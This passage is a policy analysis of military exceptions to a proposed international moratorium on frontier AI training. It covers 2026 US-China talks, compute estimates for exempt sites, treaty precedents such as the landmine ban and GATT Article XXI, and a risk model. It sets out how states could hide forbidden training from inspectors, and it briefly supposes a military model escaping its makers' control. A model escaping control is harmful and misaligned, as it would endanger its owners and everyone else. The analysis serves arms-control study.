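Bessent described the agenda for the next round on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Testing before release is the agenda item closest to a limit on training, but a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it. An intelligence agency might also never release a secret model. Exchanging practices would not give either country's testers access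 to the other's models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving two versions of the understanding, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and the other that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

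The second version is much weaker. It would allow a system to make many military decisions, by picking individual targets within an operation, if a human had approved the operation at the start. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

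The Chinese account is vaguer still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not present this as an agreement or mention military decisions. Beijing may accept Bessent's version but have chosen not to publish it. Because China has not confirmed that version in its own words, it is a weak basis for a treaty clause.

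Even if both governments confirmed the stronger version, State A's run would comply, because the agency would be training a model, not launching an operation. Once the model was ready, a human could approve each repair to the country's networks.

Bessent told CNBC that the race to build better models would not affect the understanding. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. State A's agency would use nearly the same argument to defend its own training run.

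The United States tries to limit Chinese training unilaterally, through export controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind with its own chips. If he is right, export controls already give Washington part of what a moratorium would, without limiting the Pentagon. China might also accept inspections in return for looser controls, but neither government has publicly offered such a trade.

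### Would both demand an exception?

The United States and China would probably both seek an exception for military and intelligence work, at least at the start of the talks. The American position is better documented than the Chinese one. Hegseth's memorandum commits the armed forces to a steady supply of the newest models, and the June memorandum ties the intelligence agencies to the companies that train them. The United States would probably also want a self-judging clause, since it has long argued in trade disputes that only the state concerned can judge its own security needs.

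For China, the inference rests on weaker evidence: a five-year plan, a preference for limiting use over development, and one UN resolution that left the military out. China is behind in the race, which could lead it to support or oppose a military exception. If a moratorium froze the two countries' abilities where they are, the American armed forces would keep better models, so Chinese generals would have a reason to want an exception. But the country that is behind also gains most from stopping the leader, and an exception would let the Pentagon's suppliers keep training with more and better chips. China might therefore prefer a ban on military training for both countries if it believed the United States would comply.

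Mutual suspicion strengthens the demand for a military exception. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, Trump suspected a scheme to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com staff. An exception hedges against the risk that restraint will benefit the rival, because the armed forces keep the means to continue if the other side cheats.

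The opposing argument is that a military model that escaped its makers' control would threaten its owner first and the rival soon after. Each government therefore has a reason to want the ban to cover the other's military training runs, and can get that only by accepting the same for its own. China may be especially worried about the danger at home, because its ruling party insists on controlling the army and has little use for a system that nobody controls. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a matter of "regime and party security" as well as international security.

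The speed of the change in 2026 is also some evidence that the two governments' positions can shift. Within two weeks in September, both went from attacking the idea of restraint to announcing a dialogue, and by late November an American cabinet member was describing limits on military AI as an achievement. A serious accident could move them further. The 2024 nuclear statement is a modest precedent, since it shows they can agree about a decision as sensitive as the use of nuclear weapons.

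But every step so far has left both armed forces free to train any model they like. The incident channel is based on the expectation that both countries will keep building advanced systems, and the rules on human involvement apply to systems they have already built. Fear of dangerous AI can also support a military exception, because a defence ministry can argue that it needs the strongest model to defend against somebody else's. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that more agreements on use are likely, but it gives little reason to expect that either government would drop its demand for a military exception to limits on training.

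Verification may be the harder concession for both countries. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. If a moratorium relied on Chinese and American inspectors visiting each other's data centres, a similar dispute could interrupt those visits.

To show a real change of position, the two governments would have to mention training, computation or data centres in a joint text, or agree to exchange information about facilities, and say whether military sites were included. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists import duties and the tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

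## How much forbidden training an exception could let through

If both governments insist on an exception, the amount of training it lets through will depend mainly on how many chips it covers. A moratorium limits the total operations in a run, and almost any group of chips can reach a given total with enough time. A negotiator can therefore estimate the most training an exempt site could do by multiplying its speed by the time available.

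### What one exempt site could train

The estimates below follow Scher and colleagues in assuming that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit and twice as many in 8-bit, so at half its peak 8-bit speed it performs about 10^15. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 10^19 operations a second.

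| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to finish State A's run (5×10^24) | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Total in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 years | 10 years | 200 years | 5×10^23 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 58 days | 3 years | 3×10^25 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 6 days | 117 days | 3×10^26 |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 14 hours | 12 days | 3×10^27 |

State A's run would occupy its 10,000-chip site for less than 2% of a year. If the exception covered the site rather than the run, the agency could use the rest of the year for about 60 more runs of that size or one run about 60 times as large.

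In practice the site would achieve less, because chips fail, some attempts go wrong and developers use a lot of computation on experiments before a large run. Training in 16-bit arithmetic would also double the training times. But a smaller site would still be enough for State A's purpose. A site of 1,000 chips would need only two months for the run, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a site of that size. An exception that excused State A from declaring small military sites could therefore hide the entire run.

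Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. State A's site could perform 10^26 operations in under four months. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first long computation, and called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation.

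Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more computation. His working guess for Fable 5.0 was 3×10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, which State A's site would need about two years to perform.

A less skilled developer would also get a weaker model from the same number of operations. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish. An intelligence agency working alone would probably not match that efficiency, but one that could hire a frontier company as a contractor might come close.

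### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

Better algorithms may loosen a fixed limit on computation faster than the threefold yearly gain that the MIRI draft assumes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated how much ability extra computation adds by comparing models within families that shared methods and data but differed in size, and they attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

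At that rate, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of 36 times as much computation after two years. If a moratorium began now with an exception for military training runs of up to 5×10^24 FLOP, then by the end of 2028 the military could train a model that would take 1.8×10^26 FLOP with today's methods. That is more than most of the 2026 Claude models used.

The figure of 36 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families of models, all made by Meta, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which would mean a multiplier between 1 and 2,500 over two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year, or 4 to 36 over two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls, which is what matters to an agency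 trying to catch up with a rival. It forecasts a twentyfold fall in the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, though a commenter on the forum version of the post thought its estimates too high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. But few of these estimates are low enough for a negotiator to ignore, since even a twofold improvement each year would make a fixed limit four times as generous after two years.

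The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research from 2025 that traced most of the measured progress to a handful of methods whose benefit varies with scale. Such a method might save half the computation in a tiny run and 99.9% in a very large one. If that is the usual pattern, civilian developers below the strict threshold would gain less than sixfold a year, while an exempt site with much larger runs could gain more. The exception would then let its holder use more operations and get more out of each one.

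### What a research ban would change

The draft's research restrictions would slow this progress. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects such a ban to cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, the multiplier of 36 would shrink to between 1.04 and 1.4. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would work on the most promising ideas. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, the multiplier would be between 1.4 and 3.1.

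Small experiments, however, would be hard to stop. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, a cluster too small for inspectors to find reliably. AI systems might also do the work of the missing researchers. Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can fully automate AI research, better software could plausibly produce faster and faster progress, even with no new hardware.

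A military exception could weaken the ban further. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need large runs to find out which ideas to keep. An exempt site would be one of the few places where they could still do those runs. If the exception also freed the agency from the research restrictions, the agency's methods would keep improving while everyone else's barely changed, and the full multiplier might apply to the agency alone.

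### How exempt work could undo the ban

The easiest way to misuse an exception is to train a general-purpose model and call it military. The label might be accurate, because an army has plenty of uses for a model that can write code, translate and plan. State B could see the building, its power supply and its waste heat, and might learn of the chip purchases. From these it could estimate the largest training run the site could support. But it could not see the training data or test results, which would show how general the model was.

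An agency could also stay under a limit on each run by training in stages. Developers already do something similar for commercial reasons. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both probably make new models by continuing the first phase of training on existing ones. If every stage counted as a new run, ten stages of 9×10^22 FLOP would each fall under the MIRI draft's limit for further training but total 9×10^23. From outside, each stage would look like another period of busy chips. State B could not tell whether the second stage had started from the parameters the first produced, so a limit on single runs would do little to restrict training unless it counted all the training behind a model.

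Agencies can also split a run across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Heavy data traffic between the sites would be a warning sign, but State B could look for it only if it knew about the sites, and an armed force has other reasons to move a lot of data.

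Contractors are a more serious problem because they could take the results back to their civilian work. A model's parameters are a computer file, so they can be copied without anything going missing at the original site. A company could also use the exempt model to generate training data for a smaller civilian model, a technique called distillation. The smaller model's declared training computation would leave out what was used to train the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for a related reason. The computation in a distilled model's final training run may not explain its ability.

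Secrecy rules would offer some protection here, because an agency that classifies a model has its own reasons to keep it away from a contractor's commercial staff. Those reasons would disappear if the government wanted its companies to benefit, and even under secrecy rules, engineers would remember the useful methods they had learned.

The clearest outward sign of a leak would be a civilian model that performed better than its declared training could explain. Scher lists tests for such unexplained gains among 28 possible verification mechanisms. A good test score would be ambiguous, though, because a company could have found a better method by itself. Inspectors might also notice staff moving between exempt and civilian projects, or find an unapproved technique in the code of a declared civilian run. The draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, so inspectors would have no code to check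 for those.

The exempt chips could also do undeclared work. After State A's six-day run, State B might see the site drawing power for the rest of the year. The agency could say that it was running its finished model, which also takes a lot of chips, or that the work had nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the latter is true of some military data centres. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell these uses apart by power consumption.

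They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. If State A accounted only for its declared run, about 98% of the site's yearly capacity would remain unexplained. State B could believe State A's account of the cyber-defence model and still not know what else the site had trained.

### Would most military AI need an exception?

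A defence ministry might reply that these calculations exaggerate the problem, because most military AI is narrow. Such models recognise vehicles in satellite images, classify sonar signals or predict when an engine will need repair. Training one with a billion parameters on 100 billion small pieces of images would take about 6×10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each piece. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in half a day, and the MIRI draft would not require a report. The draft also permits research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, so most of the ministry's work could continue without an exception.

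This is plausible for most military models, although there is little public evidence on how much computation they use. Narrow models can also be large. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would allow a narrow military model trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but would require the state to show inspectors its code and data. A ministry might refuse, because the images used to train a targeting system could reveal what the state's satellites can see. Since the draft already allows such a model, the ministry needs protection for its secrets rather than permission to train.

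But the argument is based on the number of models, while the moratorium limits computation. A hundred image models of the size above would take a total of 6×10^22 FLOP, or about 1% of State A's single run. A ministry could therefore truthfully say that 99% of its models were narrow even if one general-purpose model used nearly all of its exempt computation.

Armed forces also want general-purpose models, as the Pentagon's strategy and Chinese procurement notices show. An AI agent that helps plan a campaign has to read reports, weigh options and respond to events nobody foresaw, and with present methods that ability comes from broad training. State A's cyber-defence model is probably closer to a general-purpose model than to the sonar classifier. It would have to understand unfamiliar software well enough to find mistakes its developers missed, so State A would struggle to show that it was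 narrow.

Adapting existing general-purpose models within the draft's limits would be enough for many military uses, but it would not keep a ministry ahead of a rival doing the same. A ministry whose needs are narrow should be able to accept an exception that leaves out general-purpose models, so one that refuses probably wants the exception for those models.

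## Whether to grant a military exception at all

A negotiator asked for a military exception can refuse, exempt armed forces from the moratorium entirely, or grant a bounded exception that caps the exempt training and requires the state to report it. The best choice depends on how dangerous the exempt training would be and whether the United States and China would join the moratorium without an exception.

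### The case for a ban with no exceptions

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the MIRI draft, Scher (2025) argued that superintelligence would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over an opponent, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. If that is right, State A's generals would gain nothing from permission to build one.

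Critics of the Multinational AGI Consortium, a proposed exempt laboratory, argue that if the limit is low enough to cross safely, every country will want to cross it for its own important projects. If crossing it might be dangerous, then the exempt laboratory is dangerous too, however good its security. The same objection applies to an exempt army. A government can tell its generals that nobody may pass the limit, even for medicine or national defence, but once it concedes that a responsible group may do so, every state will count its own army as responsible.

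A ban with no exceptions is also simpler to enforce, because any training run above the threshold is a breach and nobody has to find out what it was for.

These arguments are much stronger against an unlimited exception than against State A's single run. Scher and colleagues set the strict threshold below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. OpenAI openly released a model of about the size State A wants, and no catastrophe followed. Some runs above the threshold are therefore probably safe, although nobody can prove this in advance. Negotiators could instead raise the threshold for everyone, but that would allow more runs. If each run carries a small chance of disaster, five military runs a year are safer than five hundred by anyone who can afford the chips. This defence of a bounded exception weakens as algorithms improve.

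### The case for leaving armed forces out

The nuclear test ban is the best precedent for a scope exclusion. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, these were difficult to detect. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons. A moratorium could similarly begin by stopping the commercial training runs that inspectors can check, and address military runs later. Companies train nearly all the known frontier models, so even this partial moratorium would stop much frontier training.

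The 1963 test ban treaty exempted underground tests, but these caused little of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, so the treaty still dealt with most of that harm. Military training runs, by contrast, are as dangerous as the civilian runs a moratorium would forbid. The nuclear powers also used underground tests to go on developing warheads for decades. A military exception for AI would probably be a worse gap, because companies could continue much of their forbidden training as defence contractors.

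### The case for a bounded exception

A strict treaty achieves little if the states that matter refuse to sign it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also accept that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests.

A state might also sign a strict treaty and cheat. If State A's intelligence agency is determined to train its cyber-defence model, a ban with no exceptions gives it a reason to hide the whole project. Under a bounded exception, it could declare the run and accept a cap, and State B would know roughly what was happening. But an exception can also help a state cheat, because State A could claim that a large undeclared training cluster was exempt, when under a full ban any such cluster would be evidence of a breach. The exception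 therefore makes cheating easier to spot only if State A has to declare each use beforehand.

A better reply to the participation argument is that governments would agree to a moratorium only if AI frightened them. Scher and colleagues think that leaders who understood the danger would find the political will to act. A government scared enough to stop its most valuable companies might also be scared enough to stop its army, so the states that insist on an exception today might drop the demand by the time a moratorium became possible. But they might fear each other more than AI, and nothing either government did in 2026 rules that out.

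### The landmine ban of 1997

The negotiations on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, show what can happen when a treaty's supporters refuse a great power. The United States joined the Canadian-led talks only for the final round, in Oslo in September 1997. According to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, it wanted an exception for mines on the Korean Peninsula and a definition of the banned mines that would exclude some American anti-tank systems with anti-personnel parts. It also wanted to delay the treaty until most producers and users had ratified it, or to defer parts of it for nine years. Campaigners feared that these changes would encourage other states to propose weakening amendments of their own.

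According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, the American delegation eventually dropped its request for the Korean exception and asked for a nine-year deferral, which would have let the United States keep stockpiling mines in Korea. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, praised a treaty with "no exceptions and no loopholes".

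The refusal was partly about fairness. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* cites analysts who thought the drafters were reluctant to exempt an expensive, mainly American weapon while banning cheap mines that poor countries could make themselves. African states made up about a third of the participants, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that they held out for an unambiguous and immediate ban.

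An exception for Korea alone probably would not have brought the United States into the landmine ban. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) required both time to replace the anti-personnel mines that protected American troops, including 37,000 in South Korea, and the right to keep American anti-tank mines. The Korean exception would not have settled the dispute over anti-tank mines. A state that gets its military exception to an AI moratorium may also have other reasons to stay out.

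The treaty achieved a lot without the United States. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. In 2014 the United States adopted the treaty's main prohibitions everywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. China said in 2014 that it held five million anti-personnel mines, according to the ICBL (2016), the campaign behind the ban. Landmine Monitor had previously cited 110 million, though part of the difference may reflect a poor earlier estimate.

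The treaty has a small exception, despite Axworthy's boast. Members may keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" of mines for developing and teaching mine clearance. Landmine Monitor found that 62 members keep mines for this purpose, and that Bangladesh and Finland each keep more than 12,000. The exception did not ruin the ban, but its limit, which is set in words rather than numbers, has turned out to be generous.

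The record is worse where states feel threatened. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all near Russia, have left the land mine treaty. Ukraine has suspended its participation, which the treaty does not allow. The treaty still has 162 members, but mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, about half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined.

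American restraint did not last either. The first Trump administration relaxed the land mine policy in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* describes a December 2025 memorandum that reversed it again and sought to lift the geographic limits. A frontier training run can take only weeks, so a moratorium that a state observed voluntarily for one presidential term and not the next would provide little protection.

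The landmine treaty could succeed without the great powers because each country that joins reduces the danger from mines, even if others stay out. A mine that Canada destroys cannot injure anyone, whatever Russia does. But if Canada gives up training frontier models, Canadians are no safer from a model trained in the United States or China. The treaty's success is therefore weak evidence that a strict moratorium could work without those two countries. Clinton argued that the mine problem would persist until the producers stopped making, selling and using mines. He had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the argument fits frontier AI better than landmines.

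### Lighter inspections instead of an exception

Scher and colleagues propose a compromise in Article VII(5) of their draft, which keeps the ban on military training but relaxes the inspections. The technical body would adapt its checks to each data centre, depending on how likely the site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. At a sensitive site, it might rely more on instruments and automated checks, let foreign inspectors into less of the building, and apply stricter security rules to their visits. Scher and colleagues included this provision partly because armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres.

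Under this article, State A could use its 10,000 chips for permitted work, such as running existing models, without giving State B's inspectors free access to the machines. It still could not train the cyber-defence model. Lighter inspections are therefore a useful first offer, because they would protect State A's secrets without letting it train better models. If State A turned them down, State B would learn that State A wanted more than secrecy.

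The automated checks are not ready. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass remote monitoring of current chips, and they cite an estimate that robust controls built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they expect that either inspectors would need to be on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off. Article VII(3) requires an owner to switch off its AI hardware when the technical body cannot get sufficient assurance about its use. If the technical body applied that rule strictly today, State A might have to admit more inspectors or shut the site. Applying it leniently would turn Article VII(5) into a military exception that nobody had negotiated.

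Scher and colleagues concede that different inspection rules could hurt the agreement if states see them as unfair. The complaint would resemble the one in Oslo. A country with no secret data centres would get full inspections, while the United States and China, which have the most capacity to build dangerous models, would probably get the lightest checks at their most sensitive sites. The two countries would also help arrange those checks through the Executive Council.

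### Does an exception lower the total risk?

A simple calculation shows when wider participation is worth the extra training that an exception allows. Let L be the risk of catastrophe with no agreement, S the risk if the key states join a strict agreement, and E the risk if they join one with an exception. Let p0 be the chance that they join the strict version and p1 the chance that they join the version with the exception. Assume that if they refuse, there is no effective agreement and the risk stays at L.

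Offering the strict version then gives an expected risk of p0 × S + (1 − p0) × L, which equals L − p0(L − S). Offering the exception gives L − p1(L − E). The exception lowers the risk only if p1(L − E) is greater than p0(L − S).

The numbers below are illustrative, with risks in percentage points and L set at 10. The last column shows a scope exclusion attractive enough that the key states are certain to join.

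| | Strict ban | Small exception | Large exception | Scope exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the key states join | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Risk if they join | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Expected reduction in risk | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Expected risk | 7.6 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

The small exception does better than the strict ban, but the large one does worse, even though the key states are more than twice as likely to join under it. With these chances of joining, the exception is no longer worthwhile when E rises above about 6.6. The scope exclusion does worst because it removes only a tenth of the risk, even with universal membership.

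If some states would sign the strict ban and secretly break it, S might be 4 instead of 2. The strict ban would then reduce the expected risk by only 1.8 points, less than even the large exception would. Fear of AI could instead favor the strict ban. If an accident raised p0 to 0.6 and p1 to 0.8, the strict ban would cut the risk by 4.8 points and the small exception by 4.

Estimates of L vary widely. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that Amodei has given 10–25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. MIRI's own view is far more pessimistic. These differences need not change the decision, because multiplying L, S and E by the same number doesn't change which option is best. Negotiators who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree about an exception, provided they agree on what share of the danger each version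 would remove.

That share is very hard to estimate for an exception. E depends on how agencies and contractors use the exempt chips. Much of that use would stay secret even after the treaty took effect, so experience might not improve the estimate much.

It is nearly as hard to know how likely a state is to join, because governments have a reason to exaggerate. A state that would sign the strict ban anyway can threaten to stay out in the hope of getting an exception. Another may ask for concessions with no intention of joining. The Spokesman-Review reported that critics accused the United States of never having been serious about a deal in Oslo. If they were right, an exception would have weakened the landmine ban without getting the United States to join.

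A wider exception also tends to raise both p1, because it attracts more states, and E, because it lets through more training. Negotiators should therefore test each concession separately. In the example, widening the small exception so that E rises from 5 to 6 is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the key states join from 70% to more than 87.5%.

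## Who decides whether a security exception applies

A negotiator who grants a bounded exception must still choose who decides whether it applies. A self-judging clause leaves that decision to the state invoking the exception, while a reviewable clause lets outsiders examine it. Trade law has the longest record on this question. Nearly every country belongs to a trade treaty with a security exception, and governments have argued since 1947 about whether outsiders can review a state's use of it.

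### The text of GATT Article XXI

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, caps tariffs and forbids members to discriminate between trading partners. Article XXI lets a member break those rules for security reasons. It has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) frees members from any duty to provide information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests.
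- Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests in certain listed circumstances. The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or take place in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".
- Paragraph (c) lets members carry out their duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace, for example by enforcing Security Council sanctions.

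Most of the argument concerns paragraph (b). The words "which it considers" clearly give the invoking member some discretion, but its scope is unclear. If the discretion covers the whole paragraph, a member can decide both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and the clause is fully self-judging. If it covers only what is necessary, someone else can check whether an emergency exists.

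The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same exception (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). The services version also requires members to inform a WTO council "to the fullest extent possible" when they take such measures and when they end them. A treaty can therefore let a state decide for itself whether the exception applies and still require it to tell the other parties when it uses it.

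WTO disputes go to a panel, normally of three people who are not citizens of the countries in dispute. No panel ruled on the meaning of Article XXI until 2019. Before 1989 a single member could block the creation of a panel, and for decades governments mostly avoided invoking the article or challenging its use.

### Russia's border restrictions

In 2016 Russia required trucks and trains from Ukraine to go through Belarus on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it barred some goods from its territory without special permission. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia invoked the emergency provision of Article XXI(b) rather than trying to show that the restrictions complied with trade rules, and it argued that the panel could not review that decision. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019), the panel rejected that argument but ruled for Russia.

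The panel conceded that the grammar of "which it considers" allowed Russia's reading, but found that the structure of the paragraph did not. The listed circumstances are meant to limit a member's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the member alone decided whether they were present. An outsider can also check them, since the existence of a war and the date of a border closure are matters of fact. On Russia's reading, a member's obligations would depend only on its own will.

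The drafting history supported the panel. The United States proposed the article in 1947, but its delegation was divided. The War Department's representative wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. Others feared that this would let countries easily escape the whole treaty, and one said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter", the larger agreement from which GATT took the clause. Those who opposed the War Department's position won the vote. This account comes from one delegation's internal papers, so it is weak evidence of what other governments thought they were signing. But the Americans also told the other delegations that the exception must not be so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial measures.

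After deciding that it could check for an emergency, the panel defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count, even serious ones. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 easily met this definition, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so a state can invoke the exception in a crisis that it started.

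The panel gave Russia much more freedom on the remaining questions. A member can generally define its own essential security interests, which the panel described as protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. The only limit is good faith, the general legal duty to perform a treaty honestly. A member may not relabel a commercial interest as a security interest. It must also describe the interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine, and the less the situation resembles a war, the more detail it must give.

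A state must also act in good faith when it links a measure to a security interest. The panel asked only whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them for its security. It found that they were not, because they concerned traffic across a border where there was fighting. The panel left Russia to decide whether the restrictions were necessary and did not ask whether a milder restriction would have worked.

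Russia easily met this standard, though it never stated its security interests explicitly. It described a "hypothetical" country facing unrest across its border, refugees and foreign sanctions, and said it did so to avoid disclosing information. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because it was clear what Russia meant.

### Which invocations failed

The test has more force than Russia's easy victory suggests. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Qatar then complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect the rights of beIN, a Qatari sports broadcaster. A pirate service called beoutQ was showing beIN's matches to Saudi viewers, and beIN could not find a Saudi law firm willing to take its case.

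In *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (WTO, 2020), the panel agreed that the break in relations with Qatar was an emergency and that protection from terrorism was an essential security interest. It found that discouraging Saudi lawyers from representing beIN was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But it found no plausible link between that policy and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ, because prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with any Qataris, and the piracy also harmed rights holders outside the dispute, such as FIFA and the English Premier League.

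The United States lost at an earlier step. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium on national security grounds, arguing that a worldwide glut was weakening American producers. China and other countries complained. The panel in China's case, *United States – Steel and Aluminium Products* (WTO, 2022), found that the evidence did not show a war or other emergency in international relations, so it did not need to ask whether the tariffs protected American security.

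Two weeks later another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had introduced it in response to Beijing's 2020 security law for the territory. *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (WTO, 2022) defined an emergency more strictly than the panel in the Russian case had, as a situation "of the utmost gravity" in which relations have broken down or nearly so. The United States was plainly alarmed about human rights in Hong Kong, but it and Hong Kong still traded much as before and cooperated in several areas of policy, and no country had cut diplomatic ties.

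None of the losing states had to comply with the rulings. A panel report takes legal effect only when WTO members adopt it, and an appeal prevents adoption until the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, has ruled. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its members. The United States appealed against all its 2022 defeats. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, by the law firm Wiley, concluded that the steel disputes were on hold indefinitely and that the tariffs could stay. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void, and a Japanese commentary on the steel case, *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置* (小林, 2024), uses a term that means "empty appeal". Saudi Arabia also appealed, and its dispute with Qatar ended before the appeal could be heard. Of these reports, WTO members have adopted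 only the Russian one, in which the state that invoked the exception won.

### The American case against review

The United States has argued for decades that only governments can judge their own security. As a third party in the Russian case, it accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said that no legal criteria existed for deciding what a member should consider essential to its security. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) repeated the argument in support of Saudi Arabia in its *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019), and in the United States' own defence in its *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021). The 2021 summary describes the power to act for one's own security as an "inherent right" that members did not give up by joining the WTO. After the steel rulings, USTR (2022) said that the WTO had no authority to second-guess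 members on such questions.

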